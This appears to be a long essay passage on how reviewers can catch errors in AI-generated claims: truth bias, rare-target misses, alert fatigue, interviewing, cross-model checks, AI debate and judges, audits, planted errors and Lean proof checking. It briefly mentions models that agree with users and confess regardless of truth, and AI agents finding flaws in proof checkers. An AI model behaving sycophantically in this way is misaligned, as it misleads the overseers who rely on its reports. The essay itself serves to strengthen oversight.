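
The numbers are only an illustration. The rates in the two middle rows come from people judging other people's lies. Readers might do better with AI claims on a subject they know well, and they would do worse if the false claims looked exactly like the true ones.

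A reader who judges by impression flags 3,916 claims to find 94 errors. Flagging the same number at random would find 78 on average. When half the messages are lies, people who say "lie" are right about 56% of the time. With the same ability, only 2.4% of the flagged claims here are errors, because there are so few errors to find. A more suspicious reader catches another 44 errors but also rejects another 2,058 true claims.

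Overall accuracy is a poor guide to which method is best, since believing everything scores highest but finds no errors. It also counts every flag as a final verdict, although a reviewer can investigate a flagged claim before rejecting it. The relative harm of the two kinds of mistake matters more. Leaving aside the effort it takes, the check is better than believing everything if missing an error is at least 2.7 times as bad as wrongly flagging a true claim (490 ÷ 180). Judging by impression is worthwhile only if missing an error is about 41 times as bad, which might be true for a drug dose but is unlikely for a sales summary.

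### Rare errors are easier to miss

The table is based on the assumption that a check catches 90% of errors, however rare they are. Research on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of luggage, gives reason to doubt this. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of the images and 30% when they appeared in 1%. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners are also prone to missing rare targets, and drivers are less likely to notice hazards when hazards are rare.

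Most of the low-prevalence effect seems to be another change of threshold. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that people who rarely see a target demand more evidence before they report one. Their false alarms usually fall as their misses rise, while their ability to tell targets from other objects stays much the same. In a leading account, people also have a threshold for giving up the search.

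Lapses of attention may matter too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. Mind wandering could be worse for a reviewer than a raised threshold, because a distracted reviewer may miss even the obvious errors that someone who demands strong evidence would still catch.

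Feedback also affects the threshold. Caruso and colleagues describe tasks, including spotting road hazards and identifying abnormal blood cells, in which people became reluctant to report rare targets only when they received feedback on their answers. The feedback repeatedly showed them that there was nothing to find. In a mammogram task, researchers reversed the effect by exaggerating how many cancers participants had missed, but those participants then became too ready to report cancer.

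Reviewers of AI work probably get lopsided feedback. They learn at once that they wasted their time when a suspicious claim they looked up turns out to be true, but they may never find out that they overlooked an error. If reviewers' expectations set their threshold for flagging a claim, this feedback should gradually make them less inclined to flag anything.

The size of the effect could differ between reading a report and searching an X-ray. But if it raised the share of errors missed from 10% to 30%, the check would find 140 of the 200 errors instead of 180. A trial in which half the claims were false would not show this drop.

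### The cost of false alarms

Even the good check in the table flags 490 true claims, 73% of everything it flags. People who repeatedly investigate warnings and find nothing wrong may stop investigating. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites studies in which 80% to 99% of hospital alarms were false or clinically insignificant, and describes staff responding slowly, silencing alarms or disabling them.

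In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined how 112 primary care clinicians responded to more than 1.2 million computer reminders, such as those for vaccinations and cancer screening. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of them. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

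Ancker and colleagues also looked for signs that clinicians respond less to a reminder as they get used to it. They found no decline for six newly introduced reminders, although they cite another study in which the response to an alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Repetition without new information may therefore reduce responses more than familiarity does. A chatbot's standing notice that it can make mistakes is an extreme case of such repetition.

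The study compared clinicians at work and did not randomly vary the number of reminders, so other differences between the clinicians could explain part of the result. Ancker and colleagues also note that clinicians often have good reason to override an alert. The danger is that they will dismiss important alerts along with the rest. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, hospital doctors described doing this, while hospital leaders worried more about an alert that failed to appear than about too many alerts.

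A company that reviews AI reports could easily make the same choice by lowering the threshold of its automated checker to try to catch every error. At first, it would catch more errors. But suppose reviewers originally investigated every flag and found 90% of errors. If the checker now flags 98% of errors, but reviewers tired of false alarms investigate only half of the flags, they will find 49%.

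### What a trigger has to lead to

A trigger for doubt therefore helps only if it leads to a check that can tell true statements from false ones. Levine argues that people detect lies much better than the usual experiments suggest when they can compare statements with facts, use what they already know and consider motives. *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* supports the idea that the choice of evidence matters. In a game that allowed lying, players caught 36% of the lies and wrongly suspected one on 15% of the trials, for a d′ of 0.77. The better players relied more on how surprising a statement was, given the odds. Compared with an ideal lie detector, people used those odds too little and were too influenced by whether they had just lied or lost.

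In Shaw and Nave's experiment, paying participants and giving them feedback made them better at telling correct AI answers from wrong ones, but they could work out the puzzles themselves. Payment would not help a manager who had only an AI's statement that "All 15 files are up to date." Opening the files would help, whether the manager did it out of suspicion or as part of a random audit.

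## Can questioning and second opinions expose errors that the answer hides?

A manager who has no time to open 15 files might question the agent about them instead. That can backfire, because people tend to believe a source more after simply seeing someone question it. Levine calls this the probing effect and notes that it doesn't improve accuracy.

An early explanation was that people who come under suspicion change their behaviour to look honest. In 2001, Levine and McCornack tested this in *Behavioral Adaptation, Confidence, and Heuristic-Based Explanations of the Probing Effect*. They filmed students giving true or false accounts of how they had answered a questionnaire, with an interviewer asking each student to say a little more. They then edited the soundtrack so that some viewers heard a supportive request, some a neutral one, some a sceptical one ("I don't think you really circled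 that") and some none at all. All 337 viewers saw the same behaviour, but those who heard a request rated the students as more honest than those who heard none. Another experiment in the paper supported the idea that viewers use a rule of thumb, presumably that a story which survives questioning is probably true.

If people treat AI the same way, a manager will trust an agent's report more after reading that the agent confidently answered yes to "Are you sure?" But that answer is informative only if the agent would have answered differently had the work been unfinished.

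### Which questions help?

The National Communication Association's *To Catch a Liar* (2009) describes how Levine's team studied better questions by recording interviews after a staged trivia game. Each student played for cash with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. When the experimenter left the answers within reach and went out of the room, the partner suggested cheating, and some students did. An interviewer later asked each student whether cheating had occurred. Other people watched the recordings and judged who was honest.

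When the interviewer followed up with "Why should I believe you?", viewers were right 50% of the time or less. The question caught honest students off guard and made them look guilty. Viewers were right 70% of the time when the follow-up was "When I interview your partner, what are they going to say?" Honest students knew what their partner would say, but cheaters had to guess whether the partner would confess.

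*Diagnostic Utility* (Levine, Blair and Clare, 2014) reported six experiments on questions chosen to draw different answers from honest people and liars. The last experiment compared three sets of questions and found accuracy ranging from 32% to 73%. *Deception detection and question effects* (Levine, 2023) found a similar range, from about 30% to 65%, when 81 South Korean students watched interviews in English. The low figures show that a bad question can make people less accurate than if they had guessed.

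Expert interviewers did much better, but mostly by getting confessions. *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014) describes a study in which five US federal agents interviewed 89 players. Cheating had occurred in 40 cases, and the agents got confessions in 34 of them, with no false confessions. Students who watched the recordings were right 93.6% of the time. Someone who believed every confession and every denial would have been right in 83 of the 89 cases, or 93.3%, so the students needed little skill.

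Confessions are less useful from an AI because models tend to agree with their users. An agent accused of leaving a file unfinished may confess whether or not it finished the file. The question about the partner is a better example to follow, since it asks for something that only an honest person can easily supply.

### Learning the facts before asking

Police can take this further with a method called the strategic use of evidence. The interviewer studies the evidence beforehand but doesn't reveal it. According to *Improving professional observers veracity judgments* (2020), the interviewer begins by inviting the suspect to give an uninterrupted account. The interviewer then asks specific questions that touch on the evidence and compares the answers with it.

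Suppose a receipt shows that a suspect bought petrol near the scene of a burglary. An innocent suspect will probably mention the stop when describing the day, or confirm it when asked about the area. A guilty suspect may deny having been there, which contradicts the receipt. If the interviewer shows the receipt first, the guilty suspect can admit to the stop and invent an innocent reason for it.

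Levine cites a 2006 Swedish experiment in which 82 police trainees interviewed mock suspects. Trainees who had learned the method judged 85.4% of the suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for the others. The trained group's result may be close to the best case, since Loconte and colleagues put human accuracy with various evidence-based methods at around 70%. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often when interviewers revealed it late or gradually. According to the review, small studies may have inflated some of the effects.

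A manager can follow the same order with an agent. The manager first gets a change log that the agent did not write and keeps it out of the conversation. The manager then asks an open question, such as "Which files did you change, and on which line does each one call the new function?", and compares the answer with the log. Asking "You did update the billing file, didn't you?" would be a mistake, because it reveals the answer the manager expects.

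The psychology behind the police method doesn't carry over to agents, which may have nothing to hide, but asking an agent for the line numbers of its changes is still useful. A manager can check a line number in seconds, while "I carefully updated every file" gives them nothing specific to look up. An agent that lists its changes without consulting its records can contradict the log, just as a liar can contradict a receipt. If it rereads the files first, it may find the one it missed.

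### Three linked questions

Asking questions whose answers have to agree can expose an error even before anyone looks at the records. Suppose complaints fell from 400 to 360, or 10%, after a company installed a new phone system, but an AI-written report says they fell by 20%. The report's sentence is clear and plausible, and nothing else in the report contradicts it.

The manager opens three new sessions with the same AI, gives each one the complaint records, and asks a different question in each. In the first, the AI says there were 400 complaints in the six months before the change. In the second, it says there were 360 in the six months after. In the third, it says complaints fell by 20%. Any two of these answers could be true together, but a 20% fall from 400 would leave 320, so at least one must be wrong. The contradiction doesn't show which one, so the manager still has to count the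 complaints.

Separate sessions matter because a model's input includes its earlier answers in the same conversation. If it had already answered 20%, it might have given 320 as the later figure to match.

Researchers use the same idea to test AI systems on questions that people can't answer themselves. In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr checked whether models followed rules that any correct set of judgments must follow. For example, a chess program should value two equivalent positions equally. If it doesn't, at least one of its evaluations is wrong, even if nobody knows the right one. The researchers found such violations in a program that plays better than any human.

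A simpler version is to ask about a claim and its opposite. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) pairs claims so that exactly one in each pair is true. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. A manager could ask in one session whether it is true that the billing file calls the new function, and in another whether it is true that it doesn't. This catches a model that agrees with whatever it reads, but not one that firmly accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent.

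### The error that never changes

In the complaints example, suppose the records fill two spreadsheets and every session reads only the first, which lists 300 complaints before the change and 240 after it. The three answers are now 300, 240 and 20%. They agree with each other but are all wrong, because they leave out the second sheet, where complaints rise from 100 to 120. No question about the first sheet will reveal that rise.

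Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied a related kind of error, in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time. They asked models trivia and science questions, then collected 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 answers meant the same as the original. Across nine model sizes, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

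The researchers then tested several ways of detecting errors, including one that measures how much the meaning varies between repeated answers. They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5. On science questions answered by one small model, Llama 3.1-8B, measuring variation in meaning scored 0.88 for errors that varied and 0.46 for self-consistent errors.

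The low score is expected, because self-consistent errors vary less between attempts than some correct answers do. But methods that don't depend on repeated answers also did worse on self-consistent errors. Even the score of a detector trained on the model's internal activity fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on the same questions.

Asking a different model may help. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, a larger model from another company consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. The trained detector's score rose from 0.79 to 0.87 when it also used the internal activity of a second model that was fed the answers. Ordinary users can't see a model's internal activity, but they can ask a second model the same question.

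### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Other studies are less encouraging than the 9.6% figure, which suggests that two models will rarely be wrong together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models a multiple-choice test and found that, when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The 87% covers only models that were wrong, whereas the 9.6% is a share of all the questions on which the first model consistently erred, including those the second model got right. Multiple-choice tests also make matching errors more likely because they offer few wrong options. A reviewer needs to know how often the second model repeats the first one's error, which will depend on the subject and the two models.

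A model is worse at catching another model's errors when the two are similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or underlying design, and between models that are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A stronger checker may therefore miss fewer errors overall but agree more often with another strong model when both are wrong.

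Voting can also waste the information a second opinion provides. On the Colombian test, the majority answer of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The paper attributes this to shared errors, but giving weak models the same weight as the best one could also explain it. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A reviewer who looked up every question on which the models disagreed would therefore have caught nearly all the majority's errors, but would also have looked up many answers that were already correct.

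### AI critics

A second model can also identify specific problems in an answer, which a reviewer can then check. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, using 82 scientific papers from *Nature* and related journals. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms by human and AI reviewers, so the study did not rely on whether the reviewers' overall verdicts matched.

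The AI reviewer running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 60.0% on a combined score for correctness, significance and evidence, and the best-rated human reviewer of each paper averaged 48.2%. The comparison somewhat favours the AI, because the researchers limited it to five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged 8.8 and could include many minor points. Even so, about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had.

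The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated humans. They often misunderstood the conventions of a specialist field, lost track of material in long papers or exaggerated small problems. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes similarly mixed responses from authors and reviewers after a computer science conference, AAAI-26, tried AI reviews. In written feedback, they praised the AI for spotting technical mistakes that humans had overlooked, but also complained that it misread papers. A reviewer therefore needs to check the criticism as well as the original claim.

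Adding more AI critics may bring diminishing returns. In the *Nature* study, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of humans, so a second human would usually have added more new points than a second AI. Some of the overlap could still be a good sign, if both reviewers had found a paper's most serious flaw.

Showing people an AI's verdict on a claim can also create the overreliance that a second opinion is supposed to prevent. In a fact-checking experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several forms of AI help. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its judgment, evidence and reasoning did worse than people without help. People who saw only search results or read a debate between AIs did no better or worse than people without help. The paper suggests that they may have ignored what they were shown.

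### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. They hoped it would be harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one. In terms of truth-default theory, a debate also removes the need for a trigger for doubt, because every judge is told that one of the two answers must be wrong.

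Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong about half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested both human and AI advisers who had read a story that the judge couldn't see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used stronger AI debaters in a similar set-up.

The more recent experiments used questions on which judges already had opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and ran 448 sessions of each kind. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and judges could question them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude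 Opus 4.5 argue about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. About half of their judges began with a false general belief about the topic.

| Study | Advisers | Judges right after one adviser | Judges right after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | Human | 74% | 84% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | AI | 80% | 78% |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | AI | 78% | 88% |
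| Rahman and colleagues | AI | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | AI | 48.8% | 57.6% |

Debate led by about ten points in most of these comparisons. The exception was the 2023 test with AI advisers, where the small difference could be due to chance. Those early AI debaters quoted much less evidence from the story than human debaters did, and often repeated quotations.

The two recent studies also recorded what judges thought beforehand. In the COVID-19 study, debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after). Debate helped mainly by protecting judges from wrong advisers. When a single adviser argued against a judge's correct initial answer, the judge kept it only 49.3% of the time. Debate's advantage was clear for judges with mainstream views, but for sceptical judges it was 4.7 points and could be due to chance.

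In the 2026 experiment, debate raised accuracy substantially, from 41.3% to 57.6%, but judges still did little better than a coin toss. Based on the percentages, there were only about 90 judges in the debate group and 80 in the single-adviser group, so the final nine-point gap between the groups could be due to chance.

Judges who had read a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, were right 61.3% of the time. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75.0% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of the total. Combining judges' votes and giving confident judges more weight raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

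The comparison with a single adviser makes debate look too good, because the adviser was wrong half the time and few people would keep using a chatbot that unreliable. If a chatbot were right on 90% of the questions, people would do better by believing it than by judging debates with 70% accuracy. Debate is more promising where nobody knows how reliable the AI is, or where its answers could be systematically biased.

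Judges can also respond to things unrelated to the truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that changing how one side presented its case moved 369 judges towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. Debate is therefore most useful when it directs judges to evidence they can inspect.

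### Can an AI be the judge?

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers often use AI judges instead, but these may also tend to accept statements as true. Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, had people and language models make nearly 1,000 judgments about whether statements were honest. People judged 59% to 64% of the statements true, depending on the instructions, while the models judged 67% to 99% true. GPT-4 also did not raise the possibility of deception when nobody asked about it, which resembles the truth default in people.

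Those models are old, and later results vary with the instructions. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that language models leaned towards "true" when given simple instructions. Asking smaller models to reason step by step made them lean towards "deceptive" instead, but larger models mostly still leaned towards "true". The paper suggests that models may be judging whether a statement is plausible, which is a poor guide to whether its author is lying.

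*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 700 statements from earlier research. Each model judged every statement under seven theories of deception, both with and without passages from the research behind the theory, for 39,200 judgments in all. Overall, the models judged statements true 58.3% of the time and were right 54.6% of the time, much as people do.

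The models judged 88.1% of statements true when guided by truth-default theory, but only 32.2% when guided by a theory that focuses on checkable details. Accuracy varied much less, from 50.9% to 58.8%. Like suspicion in people, the instructions mostly changed how often the models answered "false" and had little effect on how well they told lies from truths.

The overall figure of 58.3% doesn't show that newer models have lost their truth bias. Every model received the principles of one of the theories, even in the condition without research passages, so the average depends on which theories the researchers chose. A test of the models' ordinary tendency would need neutral instructions.

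AI judges don't reliably benefit from debate either. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that could be due to chance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A company that adopts an AI judge would therefore have to test whether debate helps that particular model.

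The AI judges in these experiments had only text to assess, which severely limited them. An AI that only reads "All 15 files are up to date" can't tell whether the sentence is true any better than the manager can. If it can search the files for calls to the new function, it can find the one that has none and tell the manager which file to check.

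## How can people be made to check when nothing looks wrong?

Somebody still has to decide to run that search, and a manager who doesn't doubt a report has little reason to. A company can address this by requiring people to check some claims whether or not they feel suspicious.

### Random audits

Suppose an employee looks up 5% of an agent's claims, picking them at random, and the check catches 90% of the false claims it covers. To catch a particular false claim, the employee has to pick it and the check then has to work. The chance of both is 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%, so the claim has a 95.5% chance of escaping. If the employee picks each claim independently, two false claims both escape with probability 0.955 × 0.955, or about 91%. In general, if the employee audits a share s of the claims with a check that catches a share q of errors, the chance of catching at least one of k false claims is:

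1 − (1 − sq)^k

The table shows the results for a check that catches 90% of errors.

| False claims | Audit 5% of claims | Audit 20% of claims | Check every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 18% | 90% |
| 5 | 21% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A 5% audit will probably catch at least one false claim from an agent that makes 20, although on average it catches only 0.9 of them. If the agent makes only one false claim, the audit will very probably miss it. A company can therefore use a small audit to decide whether an agent is reliable enough to keep using, but not to prevent a single disastrous mistake. For a drug dose or a large payment, someone has to check every time, and even then this check misses one error in ten.

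*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, cites research in which 1.47% of AI-written clinical summaries contained hallucinations. It argues that such errors are too rare to be noticed individually but add up with heavy use. At that rate, about 15 of every 1,000 summaries would contain hallucinations, and an audit of 5% of them would have an even chance of finding at least one. After 4,000 summaries the chance would be 93%, but the audit would have caught only two or three of the 59 with hallucinations.

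An audit that finds no errors is also informative. If 1% of a source's claims were false, a perfect check of 300 randomly chosen claims would find at least one error 95% of the time, so a clean result is good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. Reading the same 300 claims and finding them all plausible would not provide that evidence.

The formula can overstate an audit's chance of success. Auditors often pick whole reports instead of separate claims. If all 20 false claims are in one report out of 100, an auditor who picks five reports at random has a 5% chance of opening that report, not the 60% in the table. An auditor who picks whatever looks odd is relying on triggers again. A company also needs a rough estimate of q, the share of errors its check catches, to use the formula.

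### Planted errors

One way to measure q, the share of errors a check catches, is to plant known errors and count how many it finds. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. At those rates, an audit of 5% of the claims from a source with 20 false ones would have a 51% chance of catching at least one with the best system and a 26% chance with the worst.

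Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 planted errors. In all seven they missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system could have scored well by criticising almost everything. Nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

*EduPanel* (2026) describes a similar test of human experts, who checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught only 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. That gives a d′ of about 1.1, far better than the 0.24 typical when people judge strangers' honesty. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points and 29% of those off by two.

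Airports plant fake threats to keep baggage screeners alert. In threat image projection, software occasionally adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Real bombs are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback on whether they can spot one. The planted images also make targets more common, which should counter people's tendency to miss rare ones. Many airports also use the results to measure screeners' performance, as Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe.

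A company could do the same by altering a few figures in an AI's reports and telling reviewers afterwards which ones. Reviewers who know that this week's reports contain ten false figures have a reason to check, even if the AI is usually right and every sentence reads well. A standing notice that the AI can make mistakes doesn't make them certain that there are errors to find.

Planting errors creates a lot of extra work. If 2% of 10,000 claims are false, raising the share to 10% means adding almost 900 more false claims, and reviewers spend much of their time on errors that exist only to test them. Scoring individuals also takes a lot of data. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results and drawing on a large, representative library of images. With only ten planted errors, a reviewer who catches 80% in the long run has an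 11% chance of a perfect score, while one who catches 90% has a 26% chance of missing at least two.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, point out that some projected images look artificial, which could undermine the method. Planting absurd figures in AI reports will likewise train reviewers to find absurd figures, but the AI's own mistakes are mostly plausible. Reusing the AI's real errors would help, but a company can only reuse the ones somebody caught.

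Planting errors could damage trust as well. Reviewers may feel tricked and resent it, and they may not treat a real error as urgent if they assume it's another test. The company also has to remove every planted error that reviewers miss, or it will send out false claims that it wrote itself. Planting errors is easier to justify for a team that reviews thousands of claims a week than for a manager who reads one report.

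### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers can also commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. If the two differ, the reviewer has a reason to doubt the AI's answer, however convincing it sounds. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose.

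*To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared three such steps. Its 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which picked the right ingredient 75% of the time, offered suggestions with explanations. Some participants saw these immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them.

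| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps cut overreliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people who used it still did much worse than people without it. The steps also didn't make people more accurate overall. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, participants chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with a forcing step and 72% without one, which would cancel most of the gain. The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to a 30-second wait.

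A later test with a language model shows that answering first can have only a weak effect. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had selected the advice so that about half of it was bad. Some participants saw the advice by itself, and others saw it in one of three altered forms. The table covers the logic questions on which the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

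| Form of the advice | Switched when the advice was right | Kept their own answer when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Without stating the answer directly | 58% | 63% |

With unaltered advice, people abandoned their own answer more often than not when the AI was wrong. Only 36% of first answers were right, so people were often replacing one wrong answer with another. Still, they evidently didn't take the disagreement as a strong reason to doubt the AI. Everyone answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done without answering first.

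Highlighting and withholding the answer made people resist wrong advice, but they also seemed to use right advice less, although that drop could be due to chance. Only the reminder clearly improved the balance between resisting wrong advice and using right advice, and it did not do so for the beans. The typical participant finished in under ten minutes, which left little time for attention to a disclaimer to fade.

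Results from medicine are also mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging how likely psychiatric patients were to be violent. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians either answered before consulting a customised GPT-4 or consulted it from the start. On difficult cases, those who answered first scored 82% and those who consulted the AI first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who consulted it first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Both groups beat the 75% that clinicians scored with conventional resources.

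The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so the clinicians had few serious errors to catch, and the trial provides little evidence about what happens when the AI is wrong. Clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat, and those answers seem to have swayed the AI's opinion, even though it had instructions to analyse the case by itself first. A reviewer who wants an independent second opinion should write down an answer and keep it out of the conversation.

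Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer also works only if they can answer without it. A doctor can diagnose a patient without an AI, but a manager can't say from memory whether a particular file in a codebase calls a new function.

### Required evidence

A manager in that position can refuse to accept the claim until there is evidence for it. The evidence has to come from a source the AI can't influence. Schwartz's copies of the invented court decisions failed this test because they came from ChatGPT. The clearest example of this approach is now in mathematics.

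On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof runs to about 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read and judge in a day, but it is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), without needing to judge Claude's reliability.

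They applied four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. Computers can do most of the work of checking three of them. The code has to compile, which dozens of people confirmed. It has to prove the intended formal statement, which two independent tools confirmed. Proof-checking programs also have to accept the proof, which several did. The remaining criterion, that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, needs human judgment.

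The statement is short, and Sutherland (2026) prints it in full in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In words, the statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. An expert can compare each part with a textbook. The hypothesis has always excluded the zeros at the negative even numbers. The number 1 is excluded because the zeta function has no value there, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Without that exception, the statement would depend partly on an arbitrary choice of value.

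Mathematicians had also written the statement before there was a proof, as part of a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

#### Proving the wrong thing

Xena gives an example of a formal statement that looks right but is false. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A Lean version that allows any natural number also allows 0, which Lean counts as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as well-formed, though nobody could prove it.

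A misstatement that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because it can be proved. Suppose someone states Fermat's Last Theorem with the added condition that c is smaller than a. Then cⁿ is too small to equal aⁿ + bⁿ, and a computer would correctly approve a proof of a few lines that does not prove the actual theorem.

Readers can make a similar mistake even when the code has no errors. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and Xena estimates that for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw Lean code attached to a paper might still assume that it covered that paper's main result.

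Checking a statement can also take a lot of work. Xena describes a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of some of the most complicated groups.

#### Who checks the checker?

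A computer check is only as reliable as the program that performs it. In August 2026, Lean's developers published two reports on flaws in its official proof checker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) says that AI agents are very effective at finding such weaknesses. Lean's developers responded by adding four more checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. The program that translates con-leche into machine instructions could still contain a bug, so con-leche's developers also produced a version in another programming language, which is unlikely to have the same bug.

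AI played a larger part in this than the phrase "checked by computer" suggests. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under close human supervision. Sutherland and Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude's word alone would have been weak evidence that the checks had passed. But Sutherland published the files and commands so that anyone could repeat his checks, and other people's checkers, written in several languages, reached the same result.

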